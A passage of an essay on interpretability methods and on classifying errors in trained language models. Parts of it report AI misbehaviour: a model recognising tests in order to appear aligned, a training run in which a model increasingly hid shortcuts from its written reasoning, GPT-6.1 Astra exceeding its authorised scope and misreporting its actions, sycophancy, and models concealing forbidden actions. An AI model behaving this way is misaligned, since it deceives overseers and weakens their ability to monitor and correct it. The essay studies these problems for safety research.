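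Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, have since shown that linear maps can mislead too. They imagine adding one neuron to a language model. It records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but no other part of the model uses it. A separate pattern of activity determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the unused neuron and this pattern into one apparent feature. Copying this feature from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" makes the model continue with "are" instead of "is". The test suggests that the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural, although it has no such effect in normal use.

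Real models need no extra neuron for this because they already contain activity that distinguishes inputs without affecting the output in question. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found the false link between gender and verbs in a Pythia model with about a billion weights. They call such a combination a "parasite feature".

Another of their examples is more plausible. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, gets 99.1 per cent of two-digit additions right. It might add as children do, by adding the ones, adding the tens and carrying a 1 when necessary. If so, switching off the carry in 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Researchers had failed to find a carry variable using rotations alone. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two dimensions, and their interventions then changed the tens digit as expected if the model used this algorithm.

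They then removed those two dimensions from the model's activity at that layer. If the model relied on them for carrying, its accuracy should have fallen sharply, but it still got 98.8 per cent of the sums right. With two random dimensions removed instead, it averaged 99.12 per cent. This is strong evidence that Llama does not carry in the way the successful interventions suggested, though it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. In the handwritten network, by contrast, holding units 3 and 4 at 0 makes 8 of the 16 answers wrong.

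Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that even rotations can produce parasite features, though under stricter conditions. Restricting the maps therefore makes false matches harder to find but doesn't rule them out.

### Simplicity and new inputs

Researchers could also weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, since the network itself is probably carrying out more of the algorithm when a simpler map works. The Pythia experiments give this approach some support. Early in training, only the four-layer and eight-layer maps aligned the largest model with the algorithm, but later even one-layer maps did so perfectly.

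But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies an extra layer. Researchers never settled a similar dispute about probes, small models trained to read information from a network's activations. Simplicity didn't single out one explanation in the "exclusive or" networks either. Méloux and colleagues ask why we should reject a completely different explanation just because it involves one more neuron.

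Testing a map on new inputs is more informative if they differ enough from its training inputs. The map that Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained for the mango task had low accuracy on names that were not in its training data, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names rather than a variable that the model uses for any name. A test on more examples of the same kind is too easy, because the parasite features also worked on examples that the researchers had set aside for testing.

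Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing a model's algorithm helps predict when it will be right. One of their methods checks whether the algorithm's main variables are present when the model processes a new input. The other uses the values of those variables to predict whether the answer will be correct. Both methods predicted the model's success better than methods that ignored causes when the inputs were unlike those used to find the variables. For example, researchers might find the variables a model uses to decide whether a price in Canadian dollars lies between two others, then give it prices in Turkish lira. If the lira prices activate the same variables, the model will probably answer correctly. There would be no reason to expect this if the mapping between the algorithm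 and the network only fitted the original examples.

### Descriptions without a specification

Many descriptions of an algorithm can match the same network. If the network was compiled from a program, we can read the program to see which description its makers intended. A trained network has no source program, so we have to choose between descriptions by how well they predict its behavior on new inputs and under interventions.

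Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition does well by this standard, since the network could not add without the frequencies they identified. Llama's supposed carry variable failed a similar test. The disputed question of whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm or two may have no single answer. A description that covers both can predict which sums the network will get right, but only the Pizza explains why the network is less confident about numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

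Suppose a network follows the three-step algorithm for every pair of objects except one, which it wrongly treats as equal. An algorithm with this exception built in would match the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, because it may better predict how the network treats objects it has not yet been given. On this view, whether an algorithm explains a network depends partly on what we want to know, although the intervention results do not.

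The claim that training discovers algorithms also depends on which maps we allow. If we allow any map, a network with random weights already contains the solution to the mango task, so there is nothing left for training to discover. The claim means something only if we specify the allowed maps and show that the algorithm predicts something about the trained network that it does not predict about the untrained one.

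Several descriptions of the same thing can be equally good. Méloux and colleagues note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Similarly, if two descriptions of a network agree about every input and every intervention, an engineer can use whichever is more convenient. But many of the rival explanations of the "exclusive or" network place the algorithm in different neurons. An engineer trying to stop that network from computing "exclusive or" might disable one of its 85 circuits and find that another still gave the right answers.

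## What interpretability research should look for

Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of consistent explanations for one tiny network. Interpretability researchers, who explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it, cannot realistically list every explanation of a language model, so they have to decide what kind they want. If a network is a program, they should look for its algorithm. If training grows it, they may learn more by watching it develop. If training discovers it, they should look for structure it shares with other networks.

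### Turning a network back into a program

Anthropic's researchers started the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online papers, to find out whether they could turn language models into computer programs that people can understand. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, the philosopher Marcin Rabiza (2026) compares such work to how biologists explain a mechanism by dividing it into parts, working out what each part does, and sometimes putting the parts back together in a model. Rabiza's main example comes from OpenAI, where researchers studied how part of an image network detects curves and then wrote the algorithm they inferred into a new network.

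Curves are easy to describe, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presented a more general method for language models. It produces an "attribution graph", a diagram of the steps a model takes to reach one output for one prompt.

They first train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's layers of neurons. Its units are called features. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had 30 million of them, but only about a hundred features are typically active at each token. Training minimises

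Σ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² + *k* Σ tanh(*c*‖*W*‖*a*).

The first sum measures how far the transcoder's outputs *ŷ* are from the real neurons' outputs *y*. In the second, *a* is a feature's activation and *W* contains the weights through which the feature affects later layers. Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the second sum roughly counts the active features. The researchers choose *k* and *c*, and a larger *k* makes the transcoder use fewer features. Many of the resulting features respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas.

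Ameisen and colleagues then replaced the neurons with the transcoder. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the resulting "replacement model" predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. To exclude the easiest prompts, they used ones that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.

A stand-in that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction at every layer to make up the difference between the transcoder and the real neurons. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The corrected version always gives the original's output for that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

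The graph connects the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the possible next tokens. The strength of an arrow between two features is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to another feature is 0.5, it contributes 1. Because attention is fixed, the contributions to a feature add up. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least important parts. It typically cuts nine-tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains about a fifth less of the behaviour. People then group similar features by hand.

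### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first or memorised a similar sentence.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. Together with the Texas features, these activate features that favour the word "Austin". A path that bypasses Texas also contributes, so the model seems to use both paths at once.

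Since the graph describes the stand-in, Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing the activity of the original model.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | The "Texas" features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | The model continues with something that isn't a capital |
| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland | The model answers "Sacramento" |

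The last result is good evidence that a representation of the state can determine the answer. It resembles the swaps that Geiger and colleagues use to test for causal abstraction. But "suppress" here means pushing features to a negative multiple of their usual value, which is more drastic than removing them. Sutter's team removed Llama's supposed carry variable and found that the model still added almost as well.

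Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add by combining two paths rather than by carrying. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues traced one path that estimates the sum at around 92 and another that uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9 in the last column. But when they suppressed the 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 would give a last digit of 2. They warned readers not to make too much of the 98.

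Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they wrote, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Nobody can interpret the corrections. The graphs also show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph traces the three letters to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". "National" hardly matters in the graph, probably because it mainly affects attention.

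Some of the checks are also easier to pass than they look. The researchers hold part of the model's activity at the changed values during an intervention, so some of the effects the graph predicts are bound to appear. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give more weight to changes in the model's output.

A graph also covers only one prompt, whereas a program's source code covers every input. Ameisen and colleagues looked for connections that hold for all prompts, but found strong weights between features that are never active together. For instance, a feature that promotes the names of games had many of its strongest connections with apparently unrelated features. The connections made more sense when the researchers accounted for how often features were active together. But those frequencies come from a sample of text, so they may be a poor guide to unusual requests.

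### Understanding the recipe

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that we understand the learning rules much better than the learned weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand such code in a course. After training, researchers have every weight and can compute any activation, but they still can't say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

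Lillicrap and Kording think this is because some skills can't be compressed into a short description. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a similar list for Go, and however many rules a player writes down, the ones left out still contain a lot of useful information. Networks that recognise everyday objects are also hard to compress. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not easily reduce these networks to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't read even the reduced versions.

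The information comes from the world, which is full of peculiarities. Most adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, but we couldn't work this out from general principles. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a brain can be summarised this way, since each cell may be different and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

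The argument fits Astra's success in writing weights for Breakout and its poor results with handwriting, which has no short description. But the argument does not rule out partial explanations. Someone can explain why a model answered "Austin" without explaining everything it knows about Texas.

Lillicrap and Kording also say that the learning rules are more useful to anyone who wants to change a system or build another. That is true for an engineer planning the next model, but someone deciding whether to release the present one needs to know what the rules produced. Experts who already knew how the training worked failed to predict that a model would become malicious after training it on insecure code.

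### Watching structure form

Developmental interpretability tries to connect the training recipe to the resulting network by studying how structure appears during training. Much of it draws on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory starts from the fact that two solutions can have the same loss but require different precision in their weights.

Suppose two networks each have one weight, and their losses are *w*² and *w*⁴. Both losses are zero at *w* = 0. If we accept any loss up to 0.0001, the weight can be anywhere from −0.01 to 0.01 in the first network and from −0.1 to 0.1 in the second. The width of the acceptable range is proportional to ε^λ, where ε is the highest loss we accept and λ is 1/2 for the first network and 1/4 for the second. This λ is the learning coefficient, and a lower value means the weights need less precision.

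After *n* examples, the theory predicts that an ideal learner will favour the solution with the lowest value of approximately

*nL* + λ ln *n*,

where *L* is the average loss. Imagine a detailed solution whose loss is lower than a simple one's by 0.01 but whose λ is higher by 10. With 1,000 examples, the detailed solution gains 10 from its lower loss and pays 69 for its higher λ, so the simple one wins. With 10,000 examples, it gains 100 and pays 92, so the learner switches.

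Researchers can estimate λ at intervals during training and examine the network when it changes. But the ideal learner takes every possible setting of the weights into account, whereas ordinary training follows a single path through them, so it may not switch solutions when the theory predicts. Soligo and colleagues did find a related effect in practice, with training favouring the broadly misaligned solution over the less stable narrow one.

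Researchers don't need this theory to watch a network develop. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern "recursive generalization". The neuron's history explains why it detects things that might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

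Cammarata also trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a smaller version, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons for particular kinds. Researchers could use such a regularity to predict what will change when a developer makes a model bigger.

Most of this explains development after it has happened. The 2025 formula for induction heads does make predictions, but about a mechanism researchers had already found in finished models. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, points to a more basic difficulty, which is that researchers have no settled definition of a single circuit and need one before they can say which circuits training favours.

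### What a shared feature justifies

If training discovers structure, explaining one network should make the next easier to explain. Ameisen and colleagues found the same general arrangement for addition in the 18-layer model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both models come from one company, but separately trained models from different makers also have similar broad categories. Their fine distinctions are much less alike.

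Suppose researchers have found a feature linked to deception in all ten models they examined, and a company is about to release an eleventh. The researchers have good reason to look for the feature there and should be surprised if they don't find it, but they can't assume it is present. Even if a quarter of all models lacked the feature, ten models chosen at random would all have it about 6 per cent of the time (0.75^10). Real models are weaker evidence than a random sample because they share training text and architectures and sometimes descend from the same weights.

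If researchers found the feature in the eleventh model, they would still need to test its effects. It might become active when the model reads about deception but have no influence on whether the model deceives anyone. A monitor that uses the feature would need a new threshold, set by trials on the new model. An inactive feature would be poor evidence of honesty, because a model may have several ways to do the same thing, as the "exclusive or" network did with its 85 circuits.

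Two models can also share most of their features and behave differently. Schreiber and Goldstein's two copies of Llama-3.1-70B started from the same released weights, so they presumably shared most of their features, but only one became clearly misaligned. An examiner can use a list of shared features to decide where to start, but still has to test the model that people will use.

### The dispute over neurons

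Researchers can't agree on what models share until they agree on which parts to compare. Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder because many researchers had stopped using neurons as the unit of study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) explained that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand, because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image network responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts.

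Cammarata helped to find the circuit that introduced the idea, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. The researchers thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron retrieves it, and that the circuit was an ordinary case of generalisation. Hardly any neurons in the last layer of the same image network made sense, but after some standard improvements to the architecture, with the same size and data, Cammarata could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of them. If this is right, developers' choices partly determine how readable a network is.

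Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with a different job on each side would count as two poles with one job each. About 7 per cent of poles have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand another 2 to 4 per cent. The estimate comes from a preliminary audit and depends on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, but also responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

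*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports part of this argument. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to John the Gospel writer and to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

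The older and newer findings partly concern different things. A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still make only one kind of contribution, and a neuron that never contributes two concepts at once could contribute different concepts at different times. The newer work also focuses on strong activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero in the experts of another Qwen model raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. The paper also acknowledges that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

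Their numbers came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The study did not test the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one job.

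Even if that claim holds for every model, Lillicrap and Kording's problem would remain, because 286,000 neurons are too many to take in, however readable each one is. Readable neurons would still make circuit tracing simpler. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits directly through neurons, including one for questions like the one about Dallas. Working with neurons directly avoids the mismatch between a model and its transcoder.

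### Explaining enough for a task

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving particular safety problems. They choose a "proxy task" with a measurable result, so that success would be evidence of progress, and they try simple methods first.

They had learned this from sparse autoencoders, which, like transcoders, describe a network's activity with features that are rarely active. The team spent much of 2024 on them and reduced the error in these descriptions, but couldn't tell how useful that was. They learned more from testing the autoencoders on specific tasks. For example, they had expected a classifier built from a few features to cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but it mostly didn't.

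Their main example of the new approach is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. When the researchers subtracted a pattern of activity associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) noted that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones.

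Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) says that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their words will miss more. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. The team also studies models at a higher level than individual circuits. For instance, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) identifies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including some that never appear in its output.

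With a definite task, researchers can also avoid the dispute over neurons by testing which parts of a model are useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steer a model about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appeared to hide it instead, a finding that an overseer can act on without a complete account of how the model works.

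Critics worry about what researchers will stop looking for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability has to beat methods that don't look inside the model, only work that scores well will survive, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind team's post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their work would change the world. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one of the original hopes for interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen.

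The task-driven approach largely gives up that hope, because researchers have to think of a problem before they can turn it into a task. It can show that a method catches a known kind of deception at a known rate, but not that a model has no other way to deceive. Nanda's team don't rule out more ambitious work succeeding with time. But Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

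Overseers can therefore expect interpretability to give them estimates that depend on the method, rather than a guarantee covering every input in a stated range, which Bhattacharjee's team could give for a small written network. Anthropic's correction to Claude Sonnet 4.5 only partly stopped the model from recognising tests, so the true rate of misaligned behaviour may have been higher than 8 per cent. To find out how much higher, the researchers would have needed a fuller account of how the model recognises a test.

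## When unwanted behaviour counts as an error

Before researchers can report that 8 per cent of a model's behaviour was misaligned, they have to decide which behaviour is wrong. They can't determine this from the weights alone, because a network does the same kind of arithmetic whether its answer is good or bad. An answer is an error only by some standard, and usually several standards apply to a trained network. In April 2025, GPT-4o's flattering answers scored well on one of the rewards OpenAI used in training but went against OpenAI's Model Spec.

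Developers also need to know where the fault is before they can fix it. If the objective is wrong, more training will only fit the network more closely to the wrong objective. If the specification is wrong, they should change its text, and may not need to change the network.

### Four ways to let a call through

Alan Turing distinguished two kinds of computing error in 1950. In an error of functioning, a part breaks and the machine fails to follow its program. In an error of conclusion, the machine follows its program but produces something false or unwanted. Turing expected a machine that used scientific induction to sometimes make errors of conclusion. Nearly all complaints about language models concern this second kind. For example, when the partly trained Apertus model repeated the instructions for writing captions, its processors were working normally.

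*Miscomputation* (Fresco and Primiero, 2013) classifies errors more finely, by the level of the system at which they arise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, "mistakes" result from conceptual errors, which are inconsistencies, and "failures" result from material errors, which are departures from what a higher level requires. "Slips" are errors in writing the source code, and "operational malfunctions" are Turing's errors of functioning. Any of the four could make the call-filtering app let through a call from a blacklisted number.

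| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Mistake | The specification tells developers to block every listed number and never to block a bank, and one of the listed numbers belongs to a bank |
| Failure | The algorithm searches only the first thousand numbers on the list |
| Slip | The programmer uses a variable before giving it a value |
| Operational malfunction | A memory chip fails and changes a digit of a stored number |

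An engineer could describe any of these faults by listing the state of every transistor in the phone, but the list would hardly help anyone fix the algorithm, because the useful explanation is at the level where the fault arose.

### Faulty copies and faulty designs

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) distinguishes two ways in which an artefact can malfunction. It dysfunctions if it sometimes or always fails to do what it is supposed to do, as when a torch doesn't light. It misfunctions if it may do its job but, at least occasionally, also has unintended and undesirable effects, as when a torch lights but burns the user's hand.

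Floridi and colleagues argue that software cannot dysfunction. One torch can be broken while others of the same design work, but every copy of a program follows the same design. If the hardware is sound, a copy with a bug does exactly what the design provides for, so the fault is in the design. They allow only that a software design may misfunction in a limited sense.

de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this argument presupposes that software engineers have complete control over what they make. Modern programs depend on operating systems and other people's code, so engineers rarely have such control. But it is hard to say who should take the blame instead. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, point out that when de Haas and Houkes analyse a bug in the game *EVE Online*, they end up blaming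 the engineers of Windows for not refusing the game's requests to delete files.

Floridi and colleagues' argument is harder to sustain for trained networks. All copies of one set of weights behave alike, so in that respect the flattering GPT-4o was a faulty design rather than a faulty copy. But we could also treat the recipe (the code, data and objective) as the design, and the network from each training run as a copy. The worst of McCoy's 100 copies of BERT is then like the torch that doesn't light, because others from the same recipe work much better. Its developers chose the recipe but did not fully control the result. A manufacturer in this position inspects individual products as well as the design.

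### Errors in a learned model

Buda and colleagues adapt the classification of errors to machine learning. They argue that a learned model has no functional specification of its own, because its function emerges from the data during training. They therefore treat the model as one part of a larger system that also includes the training data and the "training engine", the software that trains the model. The training engine is ordinary software and has the same kinds of bugs as other software.

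Faults in the data or the training engine are errors of design. One of their examples is a loss formula meant for probabilities, combined with an output layer that can produce any positive number. If the right answer is "yes", the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the output, so a perfect answer of 1 gives a loss of 0. An output of 3 would give a lower loss, about −1.1, and training would push the output higher still. This is a mistake in Fresco and Primiero's sense, because the two design choices are inconsistent. Forgetting to set the number of examples in each update would be a failure, because the design is incomplete.

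A prediction error is a mismatch between the network's prediction and the truth. Some are unavoidable. If nine in ten loan applicants who give the same four answers repay their loans, the best possible network approves them all and is wrong about one in ten. Developers can't find a fault in that network by looking at one wrong prediction, so they can only check whether it is wrong more often than it needs to be.

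An error of justification is a right answer for the wrong reason. Buda and colleagues cite a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, because the training pictures often showed wolves in snow. The network may score well, but it breaks a standard about what it should rely on. To establish such an error, researchers have to know which features the network uses, which involves all the difficulties of matching an algorithm to a network. Reliance on snow is easy to test, since anyone can show the network a picture of a dog in snow.

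Angius and Plebe (2023), in *From Coding To Curing*, go further and argue that correctness is the wrong notion for deep learning. "Curing" is their word for selecting and preparing the data that a model learns from. The trained model's behaviour depends much more on this data than on the algorithms, which don't comply with a requested specification as they would in coding. Angius and Plebe conclude that a deep learning model is not an implementation under any definition that relies on intended functions, and that people should judge it by its "experimental computational validity" instead of its correctness.

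This fits the wolf detector better than it fits some other networks. There is an exact rule for checking card numbers, and a network that breaks it is incorrect whether a language model wrote its weights or training set them. A charter or Model Spec falls between these two cases because it rules out some answers but doesn't determine the right one for most questions. Developers can use it to call flattery an error even though they can't define the ideal reply.

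### Three faults and their locations

Willison (2025) called the flattery of GPT-4o an "AI personality bug". Programmers can usually trace a bug in an ordinary program to a line of code. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) instead traces the flattery to the combined effect of several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

The fault was in the objective, which did not reward what the specification required. The intention and the specification were sound, since OpenAI did not want a flatterer and its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. The weights fitted the objective as they were supposed to. The model still answered questions, so this was a misfunction rather than a dysfunction. OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, comes close to this vocabulary in its remark that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have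 "unintended side effects".

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied, by accident, to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

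If the 26 per cent rise applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run after Google removed this visibility of the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. However, the run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released.

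The fault here was in the training engine. Google intended to penalise shortcuts, but the objective the software applied also penalised writing about them. This is an ordinary software failure, and an engineer could in principle find it in the code. The learned behaviour is different because nobody wrote an instruction to hide shortcuts, and the network fitted its training objective by writing about them less and less.

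The same accident can also result from a company's unclear priorities. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* attributes one case, involving Claude Opus 4, to a lack of clarity about whether to keep training away from the written reasoning (the "CoT", or chain of thought). If a company has not decided what it wants, its software can't have departed from that decision. The damage also varies. OpenAI graded written reasoning by mistake too, but presented evidence that the model had not become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly accepts that analysis.

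In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done. Exceeding its authority is a misfunction, because the model does more than it should, while failing to report its actions accurately is a dysfunction, because it does less than it should.

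| Case | Standard that the behaviour broke | Where the fault arose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | The Model Spec's passage on sycophancy | The objective: a combination of rewards that favoured flattery |
| Google's training run | The intention to reduce shortcuts | The training software: a penalty applied to the wrong text |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's safety standard for release | Visible in the learned result, with no public account of the cause |

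The standard in the last case also differs from a call filter's specification. If one call from a listed number gets through, the filter is faulty. A release standard of this kind concerns how often a model misbehaves over many tasks, so a model can fail it even though no single action proves the failure. If the standard includes a comparison with the previous model, it also changes with each release. Developers could then accept behaviour that they would have rejected a year earlier, or the reverse.

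### Whether the text or the model gives way

In Turner's terms, a document governs a model if people correct the model when its behaviour departs from the document. The Model Spec governed GPT-4o by that test, at least after the release. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on the Sunday after the update, began restoring the previous version on the Monday, and promised to refine its training to steer the model away from sycophancy. OpenAI also kept to its standard for GPT-6.1 Astra and held back the model.

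But the passage on sycophancy was in force before the GPT-4o update and did not stop it. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. The results of its other tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". At the time, OpenAI had tests for problems such as deception, but it used most of them to track progress rather than to block a release.

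The document therefore governed the repair but not the release. It could have governed the release only if someone had tested for sycophancy and had the power to block it. OpenAI has since added such tests and committed to treating behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, which gives the same sentence more authority even though its wording has not changed.

Clear cases of the reverse, in which a company rewrote its document because the model kept breaking it, are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that they don't happen. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times, and a new sentence looks the same whether the company changed its mind, responded to users or gave up on training the model to obey the old one. Companies have little reason to announce that they gave up. If they published the reason for each change, along with test results from before and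 after it, outsiders could check why the document changed.

Sometimes developers change neither the model nor the standard it is meant to meet. The Apertus team left the charter stage out of its larger model's training to protect the model's performance in mathematics, and it did not revise the charter. In practice, mathematical performance took priority over following the charter.

Users can also change the standard. Buda and colleagues describe Tatsuo Horiuchi, who took up painting in retirement and used the spreadsheet program Excel because it was already on his computer. Microsoft had not designed Excel for painting landscapes, but its developers came to promote Horiuchi's technique and improved the drawing tools. In the same year, Onel de Guzman used another Microsoft product in a way its designers had not foreseen, to write the ILOVEYOU virus. The developers responded by blocking macros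 (small programs inside documents) from the internet. Under the strict classification, both uses departed from the specification. Buda and colleagues propose counting an unforeseen use as a miscomputation only if the specification explicitly forbids it.

This proposal suits general-purpose language models, since most of their uses are unforeseen. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus, and that this use would become a larger part of its safety work. An agreeable tone that might be harmless in a recipe became dangerous when users asked for advice about their health. But if only forbidden behaviour counts as an error, a harm that nobody thought to forbid doesn't count when it first appears. When training on insecure code makes a model praise Nazis, the praise would count as an error only because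 developers already had a rule against it.

### What can be proved about a cat detector

Someone who thinks of a network as a program will want a proof that it meets its specification. Turing gave an early example in 1949 when he proved that a short program computes factorials. The proof was possible because mathematicians can define the right answer for every input: 0! is 1, and *n*! is *n* times (*n* − 1)!.

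*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains why nobody can write a specification for "recognises cats". The input is a grid of numbers giving the colour of each pixel, and the specification would have to identify which of all possible grids show a cat. People can recognise cats and pedestrians but can't write down the rule for either. A large collection of labelled pictures can't replace the specification, because it gives the right answer only for the pictures it contains.

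Engineers can still state some properties that a good cat detector should have. Albarghouthi describes three kinds:

- robustness: a small change to the input should not change the answer
- safety: the system should never enter a state that people have defined as bad, such as a robot exceeding a speed limit near workers
- consistency: the answers should not contradict each other, as they would if A were on top of B, B on top of C, and C on top of A

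Robustness is simple to state formally. Given a picture *x* and a distance *r*, the network must give the same answer for every picture *x*′ within distance *r* of *x*. Engineers can check this without defining what a cat is, because the condition doesn't depend on what the picture shows.

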